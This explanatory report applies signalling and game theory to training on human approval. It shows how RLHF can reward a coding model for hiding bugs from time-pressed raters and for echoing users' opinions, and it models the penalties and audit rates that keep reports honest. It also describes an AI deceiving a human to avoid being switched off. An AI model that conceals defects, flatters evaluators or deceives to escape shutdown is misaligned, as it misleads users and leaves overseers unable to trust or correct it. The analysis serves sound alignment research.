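# When training on human approval rewards deceptive signals

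## Signals, evaluators and training on approval

Signalling theory is the study of communication between parties whose interests only partly agree. Biologists use it to explain why a chick's begging gives a parent information about its hunger, and economists use it to explain why employers pay attention to degrees. A sender who can gain from a false message has a reason to send one, which gives receivers a reason to stop listening, yet much honest communication persists. The same problem arises in machine learning because developers train language models on human approval. A person, or a program standing in for a person, judges the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated ones more common. The judgement depends on what the evaluator believes about the output, and that belief can be wrong.

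Suppose a language model writes a program that works on ordinary inputs but fails on rare ones, such as dates before 1970. Its answer can mention the failure or present the program as finished. The rater who scores the answer has five minutes, enough to read the code and try a few ordinary dates but probably not to find the bug. The rater will therefore probably learn of the defect only if the answer mentions it. Some raters will reward the disclosure, but if most mark the answer down for it, the model will get a higher reward for leaving it out.

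### From ratings to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such judgements into training in three steps. The developer starts by having the model write two or more answers to the same request and asking people which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, so that the numbers predict people's choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

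P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward model's score. If 70 raters in 100 prefer the version without the warning, the best-fitting scores put that version about 0.85 higher. In the last step the model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Practitioners call the model in this role the policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Most set-ups also subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, which limits how far training can push the policy towards high scores.

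The reward model learns the raters' blind spot, because their comparisons don't distinguish a program that works from one that appears to work for five minutes. Scott Emmons, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that, in general, RLHF maximises the reward people estimate from what they have observed. This is harmless when people observe everything that matters.

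### The game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the basic model of signalling in 1969, and Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, reworked it using evolution and trial-and-error learning. Chance picks a state of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine each player's payoff. The signals have no built-in meaning and acquire it only through how senders use them and how receivers respond.

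In Lewis's games, both players always got the same payoff, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The more interesting games are those where the players' interests partly conflict. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) models a parent who holds some food and a child who may be needy or healthy. If the child is needy, both do well when the parent feeds it. If the child is healthy, the parent does better to keep the food, but the child still does better to get it. The coding assistant and its rater are in much the same position. When the program works, a high score suits both. When it fails, the rater does best to give a low score, but the assistant still earns more from a high one.

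An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for sending and one for responding, in which neither side can do better by changing its own rule alone. In a separating equilibrium, the signal fully reveals the sender's condition. The needy child signals, the healthy one does not, and the parent feeds the one that signals. In a pooling equilibrium, no child ever signals, so the parent learns nothing about their condition and treats them all alike.

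In a hybrid equilibrium, which lies in between, some senders bluff. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives a numerical example. Males display to females, and all males want to mate, but females gain only from high-quality males. A male gets 2 from mating and 1 from rejection. Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½. At the equilibrium, every high-quality male and a third of the low-quality males display, and females accept half of the displays. A low-quality male who bluffs averages 1½ minus ½, or 1, which is what he gets by not displaying. Half of the displaying males are low-quality, so a female who accepts gets 2 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1, which is also what she gets by refusing. Nobody can do better by switching, and the display still carries some information even though half of the displays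 are false.

None of this requires anyone to work out the best rule. John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Warning about every bug fails this test wherever raters mark warnings down and miss the bugs, since a rare silent answer would score higher and spread. The replicator equation describes the spreading. In Skyrms's notation,

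dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U]

where p(A) is the share of the population using behaviour A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff of everybody. Suppose that 10% of answers with a failing program are silent about it and score 0.8 on average, while the other 90% carry a warning and score 0.5. The overall average is 0.53, so silence grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.027 per unit of time. That looks slow. But growth speeds up as the share rises, and silence reaches half of the answers after a little over seven units and 90% after fifteen.

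### What makes a signal deceptive

In everyday use, deceiving someone requires intent. Skyrms wanted a theory that also covers cases, such as fireflies, where "no plausible account of mental life is available", so he defined deception without reference to intent. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote his definition from the 2010 edition of *Signals*. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misinforming signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

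Fallis and Lewis accept the outline of Skyrms's definition but dispute the details of both its parts. In their counterexample to the test for misinforming, a ball is under one of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the chance that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from a third to a half. Since one of those cups is the wrong one, the probability of a false state has risen. By Skyrms's test the empty cup has misled the player, even though the player has learned something. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Shea and colleagues raise a similar objection, that Skyrms counts merely withholding information as deception. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds that the definition also counts some signals between perfectly cooperating senders and receivers as deceptive.

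The other objection concerns benefit, and it matters more for training. As Fallis and Lewis read him, Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal counts as beneficial by this test because it gives the sender 4, against 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But a different signal, which misleads nobody, would give the sender 12, and the average payoff over the signals the sender uses in that state is 4.5. Since 4 is below that average, the misleading signal becomes less common under the replicator equation. It therefore makes little sense to say that senders use it because it benefits them. Explaining their behaviour requires comparing the signal's payoff with those of the sender's other options.

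Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that arrive. Once this practice is established, the flash raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator by the same ratio, so by Fallis and Lewis's stricter test it misleads nobody. They accept this conclusion, which most people will find hard to accept. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) offers a way to avoid it by taking a signal's meaning from the settings where sender and receiver have a common interest. Between two *Photinus*, the flash means that the sender is a receptive female, so it is false when a predator sends it.

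The choice of definition matters because the definitions disagree about the silent coding assistant. Suppose a fifth of its programs fail on rare inputs. If the policy warns about half of those, an answer without a warning has an 11% chance of hiding a failure. Silence about a broken program then lowers a well-informed rater's estimate from 20% to 11%, away from the truth. If the policy never warns, silence leaves the estimate at 20%, so by Fallis and Lewis's standard it doesn't mislead the rater.

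Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) would still find an incentive to deceive in a case like this, because their test in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* is whether the receiver would act differently on seeing the hidden state. In their example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and the human sees only whether it helps. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human switches it off. Whether it acts according to its type matters less, with a gain or loss of 1. At the equilibrium they describe, both types help and the human never switches either off, though a human who could see the type would switch off the unaligned one.

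Real raters are rarely as well informed as the rater in the calculation. A rater who doesn't know the policy's habits and takes "finished" in its ordinary sense will believe something false whether the policy warns about half of the failures or none. This favours Skyrms and Barrett's way of determining what a signal means. A signal is therefore deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and the sender sends it because that belief benefits the sender, where benefit means earning more than the alternatives would.

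### Error, selection and intent

A model may wrongly state that a program handles all dates because the model is bad at dates. This is an error, and better data or a more capable model would make it less common. The statement would appear about as often if raters always caught it, at least until training corrected it.

Training can also reinforce an error that happens to please the evaluator. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which a confused owner concludes that the robot has cleaned the house. Nothing deceptive has happened so far. But if the owner gives the robot a thumbs up, and training makes door-opening more frequent for that reason, the behaviour fits the functional definition of deception, even without the robot modelling anyone's beliefs. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), suggests observable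 signs of this change: the output becomes more frequent the more it is rewarded, it recurs in similar contexts, and it alters what receivers believe and do. These signs are useful tests because an experimenter can vary the reward and count how often the output occurs. The survey's formal definition is less tidy because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's own belief rather than with the facts, which brings back the mental states that a functional definition was supposed to do without.

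Simple reinforcement can produce deceptive signals without any intent to deceive, as a simulation by Skyrms and Barrett shows. They based it on capuchin monkeys, which give false predator alarms to scare rivals away from food. The simulated sender and receiver act by drawing coloured balls from urns, and each success adds another ball of the colour drawn. After a million plays, the pair nearly always has a working alarm call. The sender then gets a second set of urns, which can override the honest signal, and a reward of two balls whenever a false alarm makes the receiver flee. Over another million plays, it comes to lie successfully on about 90% of the occasions when there is no predator.

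Deliberate deceit is a stronger claim, because it means the coding assistant internally represents the bug and the rater's ignorance, and leaves out the warning to keep the rater ignorant. Scores and outputs alone cannot establish that. Some researchers treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of intent, but Chen and colleagues are unsure whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against reading bad intent into every misleading signal, since the sender may have no intention behind it. A developer still needs to know which of the three is at work, because more capability may fix error but does nothing about a reward that favours silence.

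### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the game line up with the parts of training as follows.

| Signalling game | Training on approval | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Policy | The coding assistant |
| Receiver | Evaluator: a rater, or the reward model in the rater's place | The rater with five minutes |
| Hidden state | Quality that the evaluator cannot observe directly | Whether the program fails on rare inputs |
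| Signal | Output | The program, with or without a warning |
| Action | Score or preference | A high or low mark |
| Fitness | Reward | The reward model's number |
| Growth of successful behaviour | Rising probability of outputs with above-average reward | Warnings become rarer, or more common |

The match in the last row is exact in an idealised case where every output has its own adjustable probability, there is no KL penalty, and the update rule is the natural gradient. The policy's probabilities then follow the replicator equation. Real networks depart from this because their outputs share the same weights, so rewarding silence about date bugs may also change what the model writes about security holes or about its own confidence. Evolutionary models of signalling usually treat strategies as separate types that compete, so they leave out this effect.

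The more serious doubt is whether the receiver in RLHF adapts as receivers do in these models. Kane and Zollman's model has separate equations for children and parents, because parents who keep feeding healthy children lose out to parents who don't. Receivers adapt in Skyrms and Barrett's simulation too. When chances to lie come up in well over a quarter of plays, false alarms eventually make the alarm meaningless, and lying no longer helps the sender. In RLHF, developers commonly fit the reward model once and hold it fixed while the policy trains, so the reward for saying "finished" stays the same however many of those programs fail. Developers can occasionally refit the reward model on fresh comparisons of the newer policy's answers, which lets the receiver adapt, but raters who still have five minutes will still miss the bug.

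## When honest signals are stable

A rater who can't find the bug has only the signal to go on. In the classic models of honest signalling, every receiver is in this position, so only the senders' own gains and losses can keep them honest.

The economist Michael Spence published one of the earliest signaling models in 1973. In it, employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level, and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. Suppose the level is 1½ units. Reaching it raises the wage by 1 but costs the less productive workers 1½, so they don't get the education. It costs the more productive workers only ¾, so they do. Any level between 1 and 2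 units separates the two groups. Education doesn't make workers more productive in the example, and employers learn from it only because it costs some workers more than others. Spence's model also has pooling and partly informative equilibria, and Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, suggests that economists and biologists have underrated the partly informative ones.

Two years after Spence, the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a bolder claim about animals. A peacock's tail makes survival harder, and Zahavi thought that this was exactly why peahens could rely on it: only a male of high quality can afford such a handicap. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how Zahavi extended the idea to all signals and came to hold that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he took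 to vindicate Zahavi. In Grafen's main example, a male's fitness is

p^r × q^a

where q is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, a is how much he advertises, p is the female's response, and r is a constant. The second factor, q^a, is his chance of survival. Take r to be 1. One more unit of advertising leaves a male of quality 0.8 with 80% of his previous chance of survival, so it pays if it raises the female's response by more than 25%. A male of quality 0.4 keeps only 40% of his, and he needs the response to rise by more than 150%. Better males therefore advertise more, and females can read quality from the advertisement.

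### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991 John Maynard Smith reduced this argument to a game with one signal and two kinds of sender. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan soldier and poet who, as the story goes, lay wounded and gave his water to another man whose need was greater. The parent and child in Kane and Zollman's model play this game. The child begs or stays silent, and the parent gives food or keeps it.

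| | Child's own fitness | Parent's own fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent gives | 1 | 1 − d |
| Parent keeps, child is needy | 1 − a | 1 |
| Parent keeps, child is healthy | 1 − b | 1 |

Begging lowers the child's fitness by a further c, whatever the parent does. The parent and child each also count a fraction k of the other's fitness as their own, where k is their relatedness, normally ½ for a parent and its offspring.

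Start with a parent who somehow knows that the child is needy. Giving brings the parent (1 − d) + k, and keeping brings 1 + k(1 − a). Giving is at least as good if ka ≥ d. With a healthy child, b takes the place of a, and keeping is at least as good if kb ≤ d. The parent therefore wants to feed needy children and no others when

a ≥ d/k ≥ b.

Now suppose that the parent feeds every child that begs. A needy child gets 1 − c + k(1 − d) by begging and (1 − a) + k by staying silent. Begging is at least as good if a ≥ c + kd, where kd is the child's share of the parent's sacrifice. A healthy child does at least as well to stay silent if b ≤ c + kd. Honesty is therefore stable when

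a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

Let k be 0.5, d be 0.3, a be 0.9 and b be 0.4. Then d/k is 0.6, which lies between b and a, so the parent wants to feed only the needy. The child's share of the parent's sacrifice is 0.15. If begging did the child no harm, a healthy child would beg, because it would gain 0.4 from the food and lose only 0.15 through its parent. To deter it, begging must reduce its payoff by at least 0.25. If the reduction were more than 0.75, even needy children would not beg. Unlike Spence's workers, both kinds of child lose the same amount by signaling, but they behave differently because the food is worth more to the needy one.

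Stable honesty isn't always worth having. In 1997, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann noticed that parent and child may both do better with no signalling at all, as Huttegger and Zollman explain in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. In the worked example, suppose half of the children are needy. Food is then worth 0.65 to the average child, which counts as 0.325 for the parent, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it up. A parent who knows nothing about its own child will therefore feed it. Counting each side's share in the other's payoff, the child gets 1.35 and the parent 1.2. If the child instead begs honestly and loses 0.25 by begging, the least that keeps begging honest, the child gets 1.1 and the parent averages about 1.19. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, reinforcement learners playing the game usually learned to manage without a signal, at least for a certain range of payoffs.

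### Bluffing below the threshold

Suppose instead that 30% of children are needy and a child loses only 0.1 by begging. A parent who knows nothing about its child does best to keep the food, since giving it away brings an average gain of 0.275 and a loss of 0.3. Honesty isn't stable, because healthy children gain by begging too. But if they all beg, begging carries no information and parents stop feeding. Healthy children then give up begging because it no longer gets them food. The remaining beggars are mostly needy, so parents do well to start feeding again. Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one player always wants to switch. Under the replicator dynamics, a mixture of honest and bluffing children, and of trusting and refusing parents, circles around a hybrid equilibrium without settling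 on it.

The location of that equilibrium follows from two conditions. Parents must be indifferent between feeding a begging child and refusing it. If a share x of the beggars are needy, this means

k[xa + (1 − x)b] = d, so x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b)) = 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

Needy children are 30% of the total, and all of them beg. For them to make up 40% of the beggars, about 64% of the healthy children have to beg too. In a group of 100 children, 30 beg honestly, 45 bluff, and 25 are healthy and keep quiet.

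Healthy children, for their part, must be indifferent between bluffing and silence. If parents feed a share q of the beggars, a bluff gains b − kd with probability q and costs c for certain, so

q = c / (b − kd) = 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

Parents believe 40% of the signals. The cost of begging appears in this second formula but not in the first.

| Cost of begging | Healthy children who bluff | Signals that parents believe |
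|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 100% |

Raising the amount a child loses by begging from 0.05 to 0.20 doesn't reduce the number of bluffers. If bluffing became rarer, begging would be better evidence of need, parents would feed more of the beggars, and bluffing would become worthwhile again. The increase only leads parents to feed a larger share of beggars, until the child's loss passes 0.25 and bluffing collapses. Below that point, the number of bluffers depends on how much the parent loses by giving. If the parent loses 0.35 instead of 0.3, parents need better evidence before they give, and only 29% of healthy children bluff.

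All of this assumes that parents adjust how often they feed beggars. Suppose instead that they feed half of the beggars regardless of how many are bluffing, and that begging costs 0.1. A bluff then brings in 0.125 on average, more than it costs, so every healthy child bluffs. The parents keep feeding half of the beggars even though only 30% are needy, below the 40% that would make feeding them worthwhile. Raising the cost slightly, from 0.1 to 0.13, would stop the bluffing completely.

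A reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains is a receiver of this second kind. The hybrid equilibrium therefore poorly describes a single training run, which pushes the policy towards all bluffing or none. Even a modest extra deterrent can decide which. The equilibrium better describes what happens when a developer keeps refitting the reward model on new comparisons. In that case, a slightly stronger deterrent to bluffing may increase trust without changing the number of bluffs.

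### Honesty without a price

The condition c + kd ≥ b applies only to healthy children, who never beg in an honest population. The cost that keeps the population honest is therefore never incurred. This is easier to see if begging has a different cost for each kind of child. In the worked example, the cost must then be at least 0.25 for healthy children, but for needy children it can be anything up to 0.75, including zero. It can even be negative, if begging itself benefits a needy child.

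In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) proved that honest signals that vary continuously can also be stable with little or no penalty to the sender. Biologists had thought a substantial penalty was unavoidable for such signals. In the paper's simplest case, a sender can claim any quality up to its true one without penalty, but dies if it claims more, so every sender claims its true quality. A penalty that increases smoothly works nearly as well if it rises sharply enough just above the sender's true quality. Lachmann and colleagues constructed curves that keep the penalty for an honest signal below 0.01 in Grafen's model and below 0.001 in Charles Godfray's well-known model of begging nestlings.

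Grafen and Godfray found larger costs because they assumed particular cost curves. In Godfray's model, all nestlings run the same risk of attracting a predator when they call, hungry or not, and under that restriction honest begging is costly. Lachmann and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the cost comes from the restriction and that honesty itself doesn't require it.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, went further and worked out every cost curve that keeps a sender honest. Suppose a sender asks for an amount z of some resource, which would benefit it by B(z), while the receiver would do best to give ẑ. Honesty is stable if signalling changes the sender's payoff by

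T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is any positive number and the remaining terms can be anything. The term with B′ cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term makes the honest request a peak in the sender's payoff and rules out a trough. D is what an honest sender receives, or pays if D is negative. It has no effect on honesty because it stays the same whatever the sender asks for. If the benefit is simply the amount received, for instance, the sender's total payoff comes to ẑ + D − ε(z − ẑ)² near the honest request, and this is highest at z = ẑ for every value of D.

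An experiment in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports the algebra. In it, 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game for money. Senders of high or low quality chose a weak or a strong signal, hoping to win a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. In the treatments where theory predicts honesty, switching to the strong signal cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200. The experiment also varied the price of the strong signal for honest senders, so that they paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received a bonus of 100. The difference in switching costs between the two kinds of sender affected reliability much more than this price did, and honesty was very high even with the bonus.

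In some of the comparison treatments, the strong signal cost everyone an extra 1,500 forints, more than the resource was worth, so nobody had a reason to send it. Those treatments therefore provide little evidence on whether a moderate cost that falls on everybody keeps signals honest, as it does for the children in Maynard Smith's game.

### What is left of the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó conclude that the handicap principle has no support in theory or evidence and that biologists should retire it. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) also want to replace the word "cost" with "trade-off", meaning that a sender cannot get more of one thing without giving up some of another. In their account, signals are honest when senders in different conditions face different trade-offs, and deception is the normal result when the trade-offs are the same. If an edible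 butterfly faces the same trade-offs as a toxic one in growing a warning pattern, both will have it. High costs alone do not make a signal honest. For example, a bird that feigns a broken wing to draw a predator's attention is being deceptive even though it takes a real risk.

Zahavi's idea also has defenders, among them a co-author of the 2001 proof. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, distinguishes a handicap hypothesis from the handicap principle. They consider the hypothesis sound: costs that fall more heavily on dishonest senders can keep a signal honest, and honest senders may end up bearing some of those costs too. They consider the principle, that every costly and honest signal works this way, false. How much cost an honest sender bears depends on the shape of the cost curve. If the curve rises abruptly at the point where a signal becomes dishonest,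 honest senders bear little or no cost, and if it rises gradually, every sender bears some. Male barn swallows, for example, grow tail streamers somewhat longer than is best for flying. Theory predicts this, because a little extra length near the best length adds almost no cost and still attracts females.

The two camps agree on the mathematics and disagree mostly about what to call it. They also disagree about how often animals actually sacrifice something to signal honestly, which is a question for fieldwork. Developers need only the part both camps accept, which is that the policy must lose more than it gains from a misleading output but need not lose anything from an honest one.

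### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when sending a signal carries no direct penalty for any sender. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. The sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − t)² and so wants y to equal t. The sender loses (y − t − δ)² and so wants y to equal t + δ, where δ is the sender's bias.

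Exact reports cannot be stable. If the receiver believed them, every sender would add δ, and the receiver would learn to subtract it. Rough reports can survive, though. Suppose that senders only say which of N intervals contains t. The receiver's best action is then the midpoint of the interval. A sender whose t lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so the action it would most like, t + δ, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra shows that each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4δ. If the lowest interval has length L, the N lengths add up to

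NL + 2N(N − 1)δ = 1.

L has to be positive, so N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)δ is below 1.

With a bias of 0.01, the sender can use seven messages. With a bias of 0.1, it can use only two, "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information. None of these messages misleads a receiver who understands them. The conflict of interest makes them less detailed, which hurts the sender too, since an uninformed receiver often chooses an action that neither of them likes.

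This result does not carry over to RLHF, because Crawford and Sobel's sender partly shares the receiver's interests. When t is low, it wants a fairly low action. A policy gains from a higher score whether its program works or fails, so in effect its bias has no limit. Cheap talk then gives the rater no information to use in scoring. If one message scored better than another, training would favour it in every state, until it gave the rater no information about the program. Similarly, when begging is free in Maynard Smith's game, the share of signals that parents believe falls to zero.

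### The cost of a lie

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik models a sender who incurs a penalty for lying. Each message has a literal meaning, "my type is t", and the penalty grows as the claimed type gets further from the true one. Kartik writes k for the intensity of this penalty, but this report uses λ because k already stands for relatedness. When λ is zero, the model reduces to Crawford and Sobel's.

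If the penalty for lying is quadratic, a sender who claims m when the truth is t loses λ(m − t)². Raising the claim slightly moves the receiver's action closer to what the sender wants, a gain proportional to the sender's bias δ, but it also increases the penalty by an amount proportional to λ times the exaggeration. The two effects balance when the exaggeration is δ/λ. In equilibrium, the sender with the lowest t tells the truth, and exaggeration rises towards δ/λ as t increases. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, senders exaggerate by up to 0.1, and doubling λ halves that limit.

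A lying cost brings back most of the detail that cheap talk loses, but it doesn't make senders literally truthful. Nearly all of them exaggerate, and the receiver recovers the truth by discounting their claims. This stops working near the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. The best senders and the merely good ones all make the highest claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Kartik finds that some senders crowd together at the top however high the lying cost is.

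A rater who doesn't know how much to discount is worse off, and will overrate nearly every answer.

### Yes-men

Every sender so far knows something that the receiver doesn't, and wants a better verdict than the facts justify. Canice Prendergast, in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), described a different route to misleading reports. A firm employs a worker to investigate something and report on it. The firm has no objective measure of the worker's performance, so a manager compares the report with their own impression and pays the worker more when the two agree. This rule seems reasonable at first, because two people who look carefully at the same facts should reach similar answers, which makes agreement evidence of effort.

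The rule fails once the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks. Suppose the manager wants an estimate of a project's cost. The worker's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and the manager's private impression has an error variance of 4. The worker also has a hint about that impression, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The hint adds a further error with a variance of 1. All the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody has any other information. The worker's own estimate is 100, and the hint suggests that the manager's impression is 70.

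The most accurate report would give the worker's estimate of 100 a weight of 5/6 and the hint a weight of 1/6, for a result of 95. But the worker is paid for matching the manager's impression. The best guess of that impression puts 5/6 on the hint and 1/6 on the worker's estimate, so the worker earns the most by reporting 75. The manager is pleased that the result is so close to 70 but has learned very little from it. Even a manager who knows exactly how the worker slants reports, and corrects for it, ends up with an error variance of 26, compared with the worker's 1.

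Without the hint, the worker's best guess of the manager's impression is the worker's own estimate, so the same pay rule rewards honesty. With a perfect hint, the worker repeats the manager's opinion. In Prendergast's model, the firm has to trade effort against honesty, because tying pay less closely to the manager's judgement discourages conformity but also removes the worker's reason to investigate carefully.

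This is the closest economic theory comes to sycophancy in language models. A user who writes "I think the bug is in the date parser, can you check?" has given the model a strong hint about which answer they expect. If the user then rates the answer by how sensible it looks, agreement will often score better than an accurate correction. Even a rater who sincerely wants the truth rewards conformity this way, because they judge answers against their own understanding. Hiding the rater's opinion from the model would restore the incentive to answer honestly, but in ordinary conversation the opinion is usually part of the question.

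### What makes a false sentence expensive

A language model signals in words, and the sentence "this program handles all dates" takes the same amount of computation whether it is true or false. Honest reports sometimes take more computation than false ones, because a model has to run the tests before it can truthfully say that it has tested a program. Penalizing every signal equally won't help either. An equal penalty works in Maynard Smith's game because the needy child gains more from the food, but a policy gets the same reward from a high score whether its program works or fails, just as toxic and edible butterflies benefit equally when predators avoid them.

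Lachmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human language. A man might ask a kinsman for food by naming an item, such as "goat", "rabbit" or "apple", and then a number. If each word carried its own penalty, the penalty for "two" would have to be large enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two. It would then be too large for anyone who wanted two apples. The penalty has to depend on the whole sentence and on whether it is true, and it is hard to see how the effort of speaking could produce such a penalty. Listeners can, by punishing people they catch lying. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect conventional signals that take little effort where interests coincide or receivers can verify what they hear, and costly signals elsewhere.

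Listeners punish some falsehoods more than others. If a car does 20 miles per gallon, a buyer who was told 30 will be angry on finding out, but one who was told 10 probably won't mind. The penalty therefore rises steeply as claims go above the truth and stays flat as they fall below it, which is roughly the pattern that lets speakers be honest without penalty. But if listeners sometimes misjudge what a speaker claimed or what the truth was, they will punish honest speakers too.

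Repeated dealings can deter lying without an explicit penalty. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) shows that low-cost signals can evolve despite conflicting interests if the same individuals keep meeting, and *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) derives an additional deterrent to lying from repetition itself. A sender who is caught lying loses the benefit of being believed later. Standard RLHF lacks this deterrent because the reward model scores each answer separately, so a policy that conceals a bug in one answer loses no credibility in the next. People who use the finished product remember being misled and may switch to a competitor, but the developer bears that loss, and the training run has already ended.

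The KL penalty looks more promising, because it does penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. If the starting model usually mentions the bugs it knows about, the penalty acts as a lying cost and slows the drift towards silence. But the penalty also slows any drift towards disclosure if the starting model usually says nothing, so a developer who relies on it for honesty needs to start with an honest model.

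The remaining possible source of penalties is the evaluator. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of human language doesn't explain why listeners would make the effort to punish liars. A developer can solve this problem by writing the penalty into the reward or instructing raters to apply it. In the example, answers that keep quiet about a failing program average 0.8, and answers with a warning average 0.5. For the warning to earn more, penalties would have to lower the average for silence about a failing program by more than 0.3, without also falling on answers with working programs.

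## What checking costs do to honesty

A penalty works only if the evaluator sometimes finds the bug. The five-minute rater almost never does, while a specialist with an hour usually would. But specialists are expensive, so a developer can afford to have them check only some of the answers, and they will miss some bugs even in those.

How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a deceptive answer earns G more than an honest one if it passes, and L less if the evaluator catches it. The check rate is the share of answers that the evaluator checks, and the detection rate is the share of checked deceptive answers that it catches. Multiplying the two gives P, the probability of catching a deceptive answer. On average, that answer earns (1 − P)G − PL more than an honest one, so deception pays only while

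check rate × detection rate < G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 25%. Specialists who catch every deceptive answer they look at must check more than a quarter of the answers. If they catch half, they must check more than half. If they catch only a fifth, checking everything isn't enough unless L is above 4. The five-minute rater looks at every answer, but if they catch only one deceptive answer in fifty, L would have to be above 49.

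The developer has some control over L, the amount by which a caught answer scores below an honest warning. In the coding example, suppose an answer that says nothing about a failing program scores 0.8 if it isn't caught, and one that warns of the failure scores 0.5, so G is 0.3. If a caught answer scores zero, L is 0.5, and raters must catch more than 37.5% of concealed failures for warnings to score higher on average. A score of −0.4 would lower that threshold to 25%. But raters who grade only the program might give a broken one 0.5 whether the answer disclosed the failure or they found it themselves. L is then zero and the threshold is 100%, so concealment scores higher on average unless the raters catch every case.

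Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, add the cost of producing the report itself. Honest reports can take more work, for instance when a model has to run tests before describing the results. If honesty costs an extra 0.2 in the example with G = 1 and L = 3, deception saves that amount as well, and the threshold rises from 25% to 30%. (Their published condition has the sign of this term reversed, but the payoffs they start from imply the increase.)

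### When the checker chooses

Somebody has to decide how often to check, and a checker who keeps finding nothing has little reason to continue. Economists call this an inspection game. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply it to training in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. In their model, a solver produces answers and an auditor decides which ones to check. Both are policies being trained, each with its own rewards.

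The auditor earns R for each deceptive answer it catches, pays F whenever the answer it checks turns out to be honest, and pays A for every check. If a share h of the answers are honest, the average check earns the auditor

(1 − h)R − hF − A.

While this is positive, the auditor gains by checking more often, and when it is negative, by checking less. The auditor is indifferent when

h = (R − A) / (R + F).

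The solver gains G from a deceptive answer. If a check exposes the deception, the solver loses the penalty gap, which is the difference between its normal reward and its reward after a failed check. It is indifferent when

audit rate = G / penalty gap.

This is the earlier threshold in another form. The solver keeps G even after failing a check, so the penalty gap equals G plus its net loss, L.

With R = 1, A = 0.2 and F = 0.3, the honest share of answers at equilibrium is 0.8/1.3, or 62%. Cutting A, the cost of a check, to 0.05 raises the share to 73%. Cutting it to zero would raise the share only to 77%, because the auditor would still lose F for each honest solver it checks.

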